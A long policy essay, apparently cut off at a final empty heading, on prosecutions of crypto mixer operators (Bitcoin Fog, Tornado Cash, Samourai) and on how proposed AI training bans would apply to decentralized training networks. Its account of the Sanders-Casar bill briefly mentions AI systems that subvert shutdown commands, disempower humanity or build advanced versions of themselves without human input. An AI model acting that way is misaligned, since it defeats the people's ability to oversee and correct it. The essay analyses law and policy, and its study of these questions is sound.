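The department says that Bitcoin Fog moved bitcoin worth about $400 million and that most of it came from illegal online markets. *Sterlingov Appeal*, a report by L33tz and Baydakova that is critical of the prosecution, gives a government total of about $336 million, of which $78 million, less than a quarter, was related to such markets. The two accounts may differ in what they count, such as whether they include money that reached the mixer through intermediate addresses.

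Sterlingov says he was only a customer, so much of the case was about identity. Someone had used the same internet address to log in to his account at Liberty Reserve, a defunct digital currency exchange, and to accounts connected with Bitcoin Fog, sometimes a minute apart. The defence said the address probably belonged to a VPN, a service that many people can share. At the appeal hearing in May 2026, one judge complained that the government's expert had called a link "likely" without saying how often such overlaps occur by chance. Prosecutors also traced payments from Sterlingov's accounts to the purchase of Bitcoin Fog's domain name.

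On 25 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction. It found the forensic evidence reliable enough, according to Law360.

### Why Washington could try him

Sterlingov lived in Sweden, and the government did not claim that he had run the service from Washington. The Constitution entitles a defendant to a trial in the district where the crime took place, a requirement known as venue. *United States v. Sitzmann*, a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, explains that prosecutors must prove venue separately for each charge, but only have to show that it is more likely than not. A conspiracy can be tried in any district where one of the conspirators did something to advance the plan.

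The government linked the Bitcoin Fog case to Washington through an undercover federal agent, who sent the service a message claiming his money came from crime and then ran bitcoin through the mixer from the city. Nobody answered the message, but within two days the service had received the coins and sent them back out.

Sterlingov's lawyer, Tor Ekeland, argued that this was not enough, because the agent had no criminal intent, and so was not a conspirator, and had never communicated with the operator. If such a transaction were enough, he said, an agent with a keyboard could bring any website in the world within an American court's reach.

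The judges' questions at the hearing suggest how the government could win despite this. One judge said that every payment into the mixer advanced the conspiracy, because it added to the coins that hid everyone else's. On that view the agent's intent doesn't matter, since the relevant act is the service taking his money and mixing it. On the unanswered message, a judge said the agent did get a response, because he received a service when he got his bitcoin back. The conspiracy was among the people laundering money through Bitcoin Fog, and the service could act for them in Washington even if the agent was not one of them.

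Courts in Washington had accepted something similar before. In *United States v. Sitzmann*, an associate of Sitzmann's in a cocaine conspiracy wired money to an informant in the city, and the authorities had arranged the transfer partly to create venue there. The judge still refused to acquit, according to midpage's summary of the case. Sitzmann's associate sent that wire himself, however, whereas Bitcoin Fog presumably processed the agent's coins automatically. The appeals court evidently thought a person is still responsible for a transaction that his server carries out.

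A Supreme Court decision in June 2026, between the hearing and the ruling, could have helped Sterlingov. According to Epstein Becker Green's *SCOTUS Venue in White Collar Case Tied to Proscribed Conduct*, the justices held that a man who had falsified a document had to be tried where he falsified it, not where the FBI was conducting the investigation he was trying to mislead. Sterlingov's case differs because the falsifier's crime was complete as soon as he had made the document, while laundering and transmitting money consist of moving it, and some of this money moved to and from Washington.

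The judges had more doubts about the licensing charges. One asked whether a bank in San Antonio would need a Washington licence before its customers could send money to someone in the capital. The judges also asked about an American business that sent a payment to Azerbaijan and then faced a million-dollar penalty for not registering there. Prosecutors answered that Bitcoin Fog had handled more than half a million deposits and advertised in English, so it was plainly doing business with Americans and could have asked its customers where they lived. The court found that the government had adequately tied Sterlingov's conduct to Washington.

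The ruling matters to anyone who runs an internet service from abroad, since an agent can become a customer from almost anywhere. It matters less to someone who only publishes code, because if the agent had downloaded a program and run it on his own computer, its developer would not have handled the agent's money in Washington or anywhere else.

### How the two differ from Tornado Cash

| | Tornado Cash's main pools | Samourai's Whirlpool | Bitcoin Fog |
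|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop it | Nobody, from May 2020 | The founders, by switching off the server | The operator |
| Who held the money | The smart contracts, which paid anyone with a valid note | The users | The service |
| What the makers said about criminals | In private messages, that they knew of thefts | According to prosecutors, that people with dirty money should use it | According to prosecutors, that the technology could help users evade American police |

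Developers who can stop their service cannot defend themselves by saying they were helpless. Samourai's server had to admit each participant to a Whirlpool round, so Samourai could have refused coins from known thefts. Wasabi Wallet, a rival whose server also arranged joint transactions, began refusing some coins in 2022. Such screening would not have stopped thieves who moved their coins first, but Samourai could have tried it.

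Bitcoin Fog's operator took in customers' money and paid it out, which is money transmission on any reading of the law. Samourai's founders never held their customers' money, so whether they transmitted it was open to dispute.

The makers' statements could matter most where the charge requires a criminal purpose. Under the Supreme Court's rulings in *Smith & Wesson* and *Cox*, knowing about misuse is not enough, but encouraging it can be. Much of the evidence against Storm showed that he knew about thieves and carried on, and his jury deadlocked on laundering. Hill's reply on Dread encouraged a person who wanted to launder money. L33tz and Baydakova report that Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, promised in 2026 that coders would not face charges if they were not knowingly helping criminals. Someone who answered as Hill did could not count on that promise, even if he had never touched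 a user's coins.

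## What happened to Tornado Cash after the sanctions and arrests

Samourai's mixing stopped when the authorities seized its servers. Tornado Cash's main pools had no server to seize, and people kept depositing money in them throughout the sanctions, though far fewer than before. Use recovered only after the Treasury lifted the sanctions. The arrests and convictions of the founders had much less visible effect on users, though they may have frightened the firms and developers around the mixer.

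### Deposits before and after each event

The Dutch authorities arrested Pertsev two days after the sanctions of 8 August 2022, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. According to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy*, 230 users withdrew 48,900 ETH on the day of the sanctions, and daily deposits then fell by about 83 per cent. Even so, 487 addresses had deposited about 47,000 more ETH by 1 October.

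The most careful study of the sanctions is *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It used Ethereum's records from January 2020 to December 2023 and found that average weekly deposits in Tornado Cash's Ether pools fell by 74 per cent after the sanctions, from 1,184 to 307, and withdrawals fell by 69 per cent.

The newest figures run to 12 August 2026 and come from *Tornado Cash is coming back?* by Bitquery, a company that sells blockchain data. Bitquery reports that deposits initially fell by 90 per cent. This differs from the Fed economists' figure, probably because Bitquery looked at the first two months while they averaged over years. Bitquery's counts agree with independent ones. The company found 150,226 deposits in the Ether pools up to the sanctions. Nadler and Schär (2023) used their own Ethereum node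 in *Tornado Cash and Blockchain Privacy* and found 152,567 up to the end of August 2022, three weeks later.

Bitquery's quarterly series makes it possible to compare deposits on either side of each legal event:

| Event | Deposits in the last full quarter before | Deposits in the first full quarter after |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions and Pertsev's arrest, August 2022 | 22,498 | 3,004 |
| Storm's arrest, August 2023 | 4,136 | 4,207 |
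| Pertsev's conviction, May 2024 | 4,169 | 4,157 |
| End of the sanctions, March 2025 | 3,827 | 9,520 |
| Storm's conviction, August 2025 | 9,520 | 17,488 |

Deposits hardly changed after Storm's arrest or Pertsev's conviction, and they nearly doubled after Storm's conviction. Factors such as the price of Ether and the timing of large thefts also affect deposits. But the pattern makes sense, because the sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use the mixer, whereas the prosecutions threatened only the people who had made it.

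In July 2026 Tornado Cash had its busiest month ever, with 11,419 deposits. But almost two thirds of them were of 0.1 ETH, the smallest size, and together these accounted for only 0.6 per cent of the money. Ethereum has also roughly doubled in size since 2022, and Tornado Cash had only about two thirds of its former share of the network's traffic even in its best quarter since the sanctions ended. *The TOP Takeover*, by TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency for investigators, puts Tornado Cash's share of all mixing at about half before the sanctions, 16 per cent by the end of 2022, more than 40 per cent in late 2025 and just over 20 per cent in 2026.

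Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, report that activity on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon fell by more than 90 per cent within a month and did not recover after the delisting. Their data end in June 2025, less than three months after the delisting, and their Ethereum figures are doubtful. They give a pre-sanctions average of more than 3,800 deposits a week, which would come to over 500,000 by August 2022, but they count only 201,751 deposits for the whole period up to June 2025. Their result for the other two blockchains is more useful, because American firms matter less there and use still collapsed. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest that the major wallet apps applied the same restrictions on every network.

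### Who left and who stayed

Users are harder to count than deposits because one person can have many addresses. Brownworth and colleagues estimate that new depositing addresses fell from about 297 a week to about 70. Bitquery counted an average of 276 depositing wallets a month in the second half of 2024 and 1,884 in July 2026. It says the mixer still has about a third fewer depositors than before the sanctions.

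Criminal use of Tornado Cash also fell, but by a smaller proportion than other use. According to TRM Labs' *Tornado Cash Volume Dramatically Reduced Post Sanctions*, the mixer took in over $2.8 billion between February and July 2022 and $425 million in the same months of 2023, a fall of about 85 per cent. Criminal volume fell by around 77 per cent. TRM Labs says the criminal share of the total nearly doubled, but its figures imply that it grew by about half. Before the sanctions, analytics firms put that share at almost 30 per cent, close to the Dutch court's estimate. If they were right, it would have been about 45 per cent in 2023. No comparable estimate appears to be available for the period since the delisting.

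In *Crypto privacy after sanctions*, Wu and Bear (2026) of the University of Cambridge looked at where depositors' money came from. Before the sanctions, about 14 per cent of depositors had received it from a cryptocurrency exchange, which normally checks its customers' identities. Afterwards, under 3 per cent had. Wu and Bear conclude that law-abiding users fled while criminals adapted. That is probably right in broad terms, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because some exchanges blocked transactions with Tornado Cash. This gave honest customers a reason to move money through another wallet first, and those who did would no longer have counted as exchange-funded even though they still used the mixer.

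Wu and Bear also cite an analysis in which attackers used Tornado Cash in 78 per cent of Ethereum security incidents up to mid-2025. The figure shows that thieves still found the mixer useful, but not that 78 per cent of its money was stolen, since there could be many honest deposits for each theft.

### Which parts gave way

The main websites went offline. GitHub removed the project's source code and suspended the founders' accounts, then restored the code the following month after OFAC clarified that publishing it was allowed. Removing the code from GitHub could not have achieved much, because Ethereum keeps a public copy of every contract's code. Nadler and Schär point out that anyone can use that copy to launch identical pools at new addresses, so the authorities would have to keep adding addresses to the sanctions list.

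Relayers submit withdrawals for a fee. Bitquery found that three of the largest processed their last transaction within days of the sanctions, and that seven of the ten largest never came back. The number of active relayers fell from 3,114 before the sanctions to 1,957 during them and 1,619 since, although the last period is shorter. The 20 largest now handle 81 per cent of relayed withdrawals, up from 60 per cent. The proof a relayer receives does not show which deposit the money came from, so Bitquery is wrong to say that these relayers can see both ends of a transaction. But a smaller group of relayers is easier for the authorities to find and pressure.

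Transactions also have to be included in Ethereum's blocks. Ethermine, the mining pool that had processed the most Tornado Cash transactions, stopped handling them after the sanctions. After Ethereum abandoned mining that September, specialist firms called builders came to assemble most blocks, and validators chose which ones to add to the chain. Twelve builders made about 79 per cent of the blocks that Brownworth and colleagues studied. If all the builders had refused Tornado Cash transactions, Tornado Cash's pools would have become very hard to use.

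At first, enough block builders accepted the mixer's transactions that the share of blocks containing them rose. In late August 2023, most of the large builders stopped including them. Brownworth and colleagues attribute the change to Judge Pitman's ruling of 17 August, which upheld the sanctions. But prosecutors announced the charges against Storm and Semenov on 23 August, and it is hard to separate the effects of events six days apart using the study's weekly figures. Storm's arrest made no difference to depositors, but it may have worried the identifiable companies that built blocks.

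After that, nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that the largest builders processed went through one firm, Titan Builder, which made 10.6 per cent of Ethereum's blocks. That was enough to keep the mixer working, because Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds and users who had to wait for a Titan block would have waited about two minutes on average. Titan does not seem to have done this for the money, since blocks with Tornado Cash transactions paid lower fees than other blocks. Brownworth and colleagues infer that those who kept processing the transactions had philosophical reasons, though a firm outside the United States might have seen no legal reason to refuse.

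All these parts needed people to keep working. A host had to keep a website online, a relayer had to pay gas, and a builder had to choose transactions for each new block. The sanctions gave each of them a reason to stop. The pools kept running without anyone's work, so no one's departure would have stopped them. If the pools had needed regular repairs, arresting the people who knew the code best would have done far more damage.

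The DAO did need people's attention, and on 22 May 2023 an attacker gained full control of its votes. The price of TORN fell by 40 per cent before the attacker gave up control. The DAO had no power over the pools, so the attacker could not access the deposits in them.

### Why losing honest users hurts criminals

A thief with a lot of money needs many other people's deposits to hide it. The Dutch charge against Pertsev included 175,100 ETH from the Ronin theft. Users deposited about 610,000 ETH in the second quarter of 2022, when the thieves were using the mixer, but only 63,200 ETH in the last quarter. The Ronin thieves could still have used the pools then, but their money would have been nearly three times everyone else's new deposits combined. Investigators could have assumed that most large withdrawals in the following months were theirs, without breaking the mixer's cryptography.

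Thieves also have to spend the money. Nadler and Schär argue that banks and exchanges can ask for a report from the mixer's compliance tool, which thieves cannot hand over without exposing themselves. When honest people leave, money from the mixer looks more suspicious. In 2023 TRM Labs reported that North Korean hackers had largely abandoned Tornado Cash for Bitcoin mixers. They may have had other reasons, but having fewer users would have made the mixer less useful for hiding sums as large as theirs.

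Brownworth and colleagues found, however, that after the first withdrawals the number of unclaimed deposits rose above its earlier average in every Ether pool except the largest. They concluded that the mixer's basic function was intact. According to Bitquery, the pools held 316,375 ETH by the end of 2025, far more than the pre-sanctions high of about 215,000.

But a large balance can belong to very few people. The hundred largest depositing wallets have supplied 42 per cent of the Ether since the delisting, compared with 24 per cent before the sanctions. On 5 November 2025, sixteen wallets with no previous history made large deposits within three hours, and three of them put in exactly 5,200 ETH. Deposits that day totalled 106,940 ETH, about a third of the quarter's total. Bitquery does not say who was responsible, but it thinks a few operators were running scripts. If one person controlled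 all sixteen wallets, their deposits of thousands of coins added only one person to the crowd.

This dependence on other users is why Tornado Cash was more vulnerable than PGP, which kept spreading while it was under investigation. Two people with PGP could write to each other in private even if everyone else had stopped using it. Launching a copy of Tornado Cash is nearly as easy as copying PGP, but the first person to use the new pools would have no other users to hide among.

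### Did the cases deter other developers?

Coin Center and the DeFi Education Fund complain that developers of privacy tools lack guidance. This is a reasonable argument about incentives, but it is not evidence of how many developers changed their behavior.

The evidence about companies is firmer. Within days of the Samourai arrests in April 2024, ACINQ, the French company behind the non-custodial Bitcoin wallet Phoenix, announced that it would withdraw the app from American app stores because it was unsure whether the authorities would treat wallet providers as money transmitters. Phoenix returned in April 2025, the month of Blanche's memorandum on digital-asset prosecutions. The company that ran Wasabi Wallet's mixing server blocked American users soon after the same arrests and shut the server down in June 2024. Nobody had charged either company with a crime.

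Wasabi's software kept working after the company ended its service, because other people could run servers for it. TRM Labs reports that Wasabi received more money than any other mixer in the first half of 2026.

Wu and Bear suggest that legal uncertainty also deterred users across the sector. They found that average daily transactions on all Ethereum privacy tools fell by 48 per cent after the sanctions. But Tornado Cash's own collapse accounts for some of that drop, so the figure doesn't show how much use of the other tools fell.

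Some developers kept building privacy tools and added safeguards. Railgun, another Ethereum privacy tool, adopted a system in May 2023 that checks deposits against lists of addresses linked to hacks, scams and sanctions. Railgun's share of transactions on such tools rose from 13 per cent in 2022 to about 70 per cent in 2025. Privacy Pools, which launched in March 2025, accepts any deposit but makes users prove on withdrawal that their money belongs to a set of deposits that passed screening. Supporters of the prosecutions could fairly call this a good result, since people can still get privacy while known thieves find it harder to use the tools.

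Contrary to the advocacy groups' view, the charges support the idea that only people who operated services had reason to worry. Pertsev, Storm and the Samourai founders all launched and ran a service. A programmer who contributes to a privacy project but has no part in its website, fees or promotion has little to fear from these cases.

That distinction is less reassuring to someone who wants to release a finished product, because somebody has to launch it and most products need maintenance. After Judge Failla's ruling on control and the prosecutor's answer to her about maintenance, a lawful developer could reasonably have decided to stop. Railgun's growth does not show how many people decided not to start a project. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the number of contributors to privacy projects before and after the arrests with the number for similar projects that carried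 no legal risk.

The new tools are also easier for governments to influence. Railgun and Privacy Pools rely on outside firms to update their lists of suspect addresses. Users must trust those firms to be accurate and not to block lawful activity, and officials can pressure the firms in a way they never could with the Tornado Cash pools.

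## Decentralized AI training and the proposals to ban large training runs

Tornado Cash's main pools kept running after the arrests because they needed no further work from anybody. An AI training run needs many chips computing for weeks or months, so its organiser depends on the people who own the chips. In decentralized training, those people are independent contributors who link their machines over the internet. Several groups have trained models this way without breaking any known law, but a proposed treaty and a bill in the US Congress would forbid the largest or most dangerous training, whoever carried it out.

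### How contributors train one model over the internet

Companies usually train a large model inside one data centre. Thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, split the work and exchange results several times a second over very fast cables. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI explains that every transfer between chips takes time, and that over long distances even the speed of light in a cable causes delays. Ordinary internet connections are also much slower and less reliable.

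Researchers got around this by making the computers communicate less often. In outline, a round of training works like this:

1. Every contributor starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each one trains that copy on its own share of the data for many steps, without contacting the others. The copies gradually drift apart.
3. Each contributor works out how its copy has changed, compresses the changes and sends them off.
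4. A coordinator, or the contributors' computers between them, averages the changes. Everyone applies the average and begins the next round with the same model.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that such methods often cut communication by a factor of as much as 500. It also reports that the computers training INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion weights, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. At two bytes per weight, the whole model takes up about 20 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can send in under three minutes. Sending it after every training step would be far too slow, but sending it every 38 minutes takes about 7 per cent of the time, even without compression.

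The longer the copies of the model train separately, the more their changes conflict, and averaging those changes wastes some of the work. Companies that can afford a single very large data centre still want one, which suggests that the loss is substantial.

### One owner with several sites, or many independent contributors

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralised training, which people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation runs the whole job across several data centres, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 1.5. A company may do this because no single site can supply enough electricity. The largest runs already draw well over 100 megawatts and could need 5 gigawatts by 2030. A government that wants to regulate a distributed run can identify the company responsible.

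One paper reserves the word "decentralised" for training on computers that a community provides, with no central body in charge. Nobody had fully met that standard when the paper was written. Its own example, INTELLECT-1, came from the start-up Prime Intellect and accepted only approved participants. It makes more sense to treat decentralization as a matter of degree.

How decentralized a training run is depends on two kinds of control. Someone has technical control if all the updates pass through a single server that merges them, and organizational control if they assign the work, watch the machines and manage the resources. In a peer-to-peer design, the contributors' computers share both jobs. A newcomer can join without anyone's permission, other computers check its work using cryptographic proofs, and the run continues if a machine drops out. Prime Intellect has said this is its goal.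 Kryś and colleagues compare the design to Ethereum.

### The projects so far

By 2025 Prime Intellect and another start-up, Nous Research, had each trained models of roughly 10 billion weights using GPUs on different continents. These models scored worse than similarly sized ones trained in single data centres, although the main aim had been to show that such training was possible. Prime Intellect then used decentralized post-training (further training of a finished model) to make a reasoning model called INTELLECT-2. In one set of tests it seemed to do worse than the model it started from. Kryś and colleagues point out that the decentralized method may not have been the cause, since the same kind of post-training has also given disappointing results elsewhere.

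*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a much larger run, which trained a model with 72 billion weights. Its developers say the run far exceeded earlier ones over globally scattered computers in both model size and computing used. Anyone could join it, whereas the runs that trained INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, a model trained on Nous Research's Psyche network, were open only to participants on an approved list. The developers found the model broadly competitive with ones of similar size trained in data centres, including some of Meta's LLaMA models. They acknowledge that the comparison was not fully controlled, because the models were trained on different data and different amounts of it. They also compared it with earlier models, not with the best systems of 2026.

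A project can ask people to lend hardware for free, or it can pay them in money or tokens. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak. That shows how many people will help a cause they like, but simulating proteins is very different from training AI, so the same number of volunteers might not be able to train a very large model.

Who can stop a run depends on its design. An organisation that approves participants can turn them away, and if its servers merge the results, it can end the run by switching them off. If anyone can join, the organisation can't turn people away, but it may still be able to switch off the servers. Similarly, Samourai's founders let anyone use their mixer but could have shut down its server at any time.

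Most of these projects have companies behind them. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the most prominent start-ups had raised about $145 million in venture capital by 2025, including $50 million for Nous Research, $43 million for Gensyn and $20 million for Prime Intellect. They say the movement wants collectively owned models that can rival those of the biggest companies. They also see a privacy benefit, because people could let a model learn from their data without handing the data over. Like the honest users in the mixer cases, these lawful purposes make it harder to say that the technology exists for crime.

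The projects involve up to six roles. One of these, token voter, exists only in projects that issue voting tokens, as Tornado Cash did.

| Role | What the person does | When the run needs them |
|---|---|---|
| Code author | Writes the training software | Before it starts, and for repairs |
| Funder | Pays for staff, hardware or rewards | Mostly before it starts |
| Coordinator | Assigns work, merges results and may approve participants | Throughout |
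| Compute contributor | Runs part of the training on their own or rented hardware | Throughout, though others can take over |
| Token voter | Votes on the project's rules or spending | When there is a vote |
| Publisher of weights | Releases the finished model | After it ends |

A start-up may fill several of these roles, while a stranger with a few GPUs may fill only one. Establishing what the law would forbid does not establish which of them a prosecutor could charge.

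### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believes that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would probably wipe out humanity if anyone built it with present methods. In November 2025 its staff published a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The MIRI draft is far more detailed, and the United States and China would lead the agreement.

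Its central rule is a limit on the FLOP used in training:

| Training run | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report it in advance, use only approved methods, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

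A technical body under the treaty could make exceptions for work it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

The upper limit of 10^24 FLOP is low. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed it by mid-2025, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with public weights, took about 3 × 10^24. They would rather limit what models can do, but they limit computation because it can be counted, while nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. They set the limit low partly because training methods keep improving, so the same amount of computation produces more capable models.

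Decentralized projects are already working near this limit of 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of one. A model the size of Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights, would therefore reach the limit after about 2.3 trillion tokens, slightly more than the 2 trillion on which Meta trained its Llama 2 models in 2023.

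The second main rule would require owners to keep any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, in a registered and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Sixteen H100s alone would need about two years to reach the upper limit. Chips in different places also count as one set if their owners have networked them to work on a job together. A decentralized run with more combined power than 16 H100s would therefore break the rule even if each contributor owned a single chip.

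### What the draft would mean for individuals

The draft treaty would have each government promise not to carry out forbidden training or let anyone in its territory do so. Each government would decide how to punish people who broke the ban. Scher and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Congress turned into American law through a separate statute.

The draft restricts research on decentralized training methods that would let people develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and research aimed at getting around the FLOP limits. A division of the technical body would sort restricted research into work that states must monitor and work they must ban. States would also promise not to fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Each state would need an agency with the power to impose deterrent penalties on people who did restricted research. The draft doesn't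 specify sentences, but Scher and colleagues say the penalties may need to be severe, and suggest that governments might consider extending the idea of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

Under the draft's definitions, unauthorised AI development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This avoids arguments between governments about motives, but a legislature could not simply copy the clause into an American criminal statute that required such an aim. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors that the law presumes a defendant's intent. A legislature could instead make the training itself the offence, so that prosecutors would not have to prove what the trainer hoped to build.

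Scher and colleagues cite the arms export rules behind the Zimmermann inquiry as a precedent for containing research, but the precedent is weak because PGP spread abroad anyway. Their case on hardware is stronger, because anyone could run PGP on a home computer, while a large training run needs expensive chips that few companies make.

The draft treaty relies heavily on informers. Its protections cover employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers and others who in good faith give credible information about violations. States would have to protect them and their families from retaliation, including dismissal, prosecution and imprisonment, and offer them asylum. Any contract that forbade them to speak would be void. Paying informers is mentioned as an option, but the treaty text does not require it.

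It is unclear how far this would protect a participant who reported a run after contributing to it. The draft forbids criminal action in retaliation for the report, but a prosecutor could say the charges were for the earlier training. A legislature that wanted members of a group to come forward would probably need to promise them immunity explicitly.

Under the draft treaty, if a country could not or would not stop a dangerous run on its territory, other members could, as a last resort, sabotage the computers or destroy them by military force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

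### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal department wrote safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

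In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsors Sanders and Casar describe penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban or the pause, including up to 20 years in prison for individuals. They compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Organisations would face the "corporate death penalty", a legal action that forces a company to dissolve permanently, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

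Unlike MIRI's approach, this ban depends on what a system can do. In the summary, superintelligence includes any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. In the sponsors' release from the day of introduction, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the AI must exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. An earlier announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also listed systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

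The difference between "match" and "exceed" could decide whether a particular model was illegal. Neither the summary nor the release gives a FLOP figure, and a group training a large model cannot be sure in advance how capable the model will be. Someone who lent the group a few GPUs would know even less. A FLOP limit is crude, but a person can check a planned run against it. The pause might apply to a decentralized project sooner than the ban would, depending on which models count as advanced.

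The summary also does not specify what state of mind prosecutors would have to prove. The word "attempts" suggests some kind of purpose, since American law usually punishes an attempt only if the person intended to commit the crime. That would help contributors who did not know what they were contributing to.

Casar said the bill also targets AI systems that build more advanced versions of themselves without human input and forbids using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The Los Angeles Times considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The day before the bill was introduced, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence."

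### Laws already in force

No known law makes a training run a crime because of its size. Laws that use a FLOP threshold instead impose duties on developers who exceed it. The main example is the European Union's AI Act (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Training the model remains legal, but the European Commission can fine a developer who breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

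In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed that September, sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers who break its disclosure rules. A fine set as a percentage of turnover would have little effect on a volunteer group with no revenue, and the group might have no company for a regulator to fine. The proposals for prison sentences would therefore make much more difference to such a group than to a large company.

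Ansari also points out that the European and former American rules relied on developers to report their own figures, and that neither government could check them independently. A criminal ban would need a way to verify them, since people facing 20 years in prison would not report them voluntarily.

### Would decentralized training defeat the limits?

People were debating whether decentralized training undermines compute limits before anyone drafted a criminal ban. In 2024, after California's governor vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional argued in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that FLOP limits were a weak basis for lasting regulation. It argued that developers learn to do more with less computing, so a fixed limit soon misses capable models, and that decentralized training could hide the true size of a run from the authorities.

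Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that fears about decentralized training were overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train the most advanced models, even when all of a company's sites are counted together, so governments have few companies to watch. Data centres big enough to matter are hard to hide, and linking them takes construction work that officials would notice.

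Both sides were mostly discussing companies that divide a run among data centres, and Heim and Pilz's reply is convincing for that case. It applies less to runs shared among thousands of small contributors. Erdil thinks that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers is almost impossible because the internet is too slow. He may be right, but a group can break MIRI's proposed limit without reaching the frontier. It only has to pass 10^24 FLOP, and the Covenant-72B run suggests that a decentralized project could do so.

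More efficient training methods also weaken the limit over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in about two years at the slowest rate, or in seven months at the fastest. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or stop the research that makes training more efficient, which is why the MIRI draft restricts research.

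Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did, could make decentralized training easier because the computers need to exchange updates less often. According to Transformer, this could weaken the case for complacency, though Erdil stresses that this is uncertain. The draft's separate limit on further training of existing models would cover some of this training, but Kryś and colleagues think post-training is especially well suited to scattered computers.

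Studies find that training can be spread over machines that are each too small to need registration. MIRI accepted this in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). Its draft had always banned such networks, but inspectors who found one small site might have been unable to prove that it was part of a network. MIRI therefore added a limit on the chips' total memory to the definition of a cluster that owners must register. It estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret run, but this is based on a simulation that extends published results to scales nobody has tried, and MIRI is defending its own plan.

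MIRI's stronger argument is that the staff of a secret network could report it. The network would need chips missed by the initial count, and people to install and maintain machines at a great many sites. MIRI concludes that such an operation would very probably be discovered.

That argument applies even more strongly to a volunteer project. A group that recruits in public cannot keep its existence secret, and if anyone can join, an undercover agent can too, just as an agent became a customer of Bitcoin Fog. If the group admits only people it trusts, it will struggle to collect enough chips. A wealthy organisation or a government could avoid this problem by buying the hardware and paying people to keep quiet, so the treaty would be harder to enforce against either of these.

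Finding a run does not stop it. Kryś and colleagues warn that there would be no obvious way to shut down a truly peer-to-peer network and nobody clearly accountable for it. But the network would still need its contributors to keep their machines on, which would make it more like Tornado Cash's relayers, many of whom quit after the sanctions, than like its pools. The threat of prison might also lead people who had joined for fun or a small payment to quit. It would have less effect on those who believed in the cause or lived in a country that refused to enforce the ban.

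According to Barnett, if these measures failed, governments could register even smaller groups of chips, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or have intelligence agencies target the networks. Each step would intrude further on people who were not training anything, and a skilled adversary might still avoid detection. He considers advances in decentralized training difficult to reverse, because governments cannot easily make researchers forget a method that works.

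The authorities would also have to act before a training run ended. Barnett notes that training an advanced model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a few GPUs in a single cluster can run it afterwards. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Arresting a group's members after they had published the weights would not recall the model, just as charging Zimmermann would not have recalled PGP.

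## Who in a decentralized training group could be prosecuted

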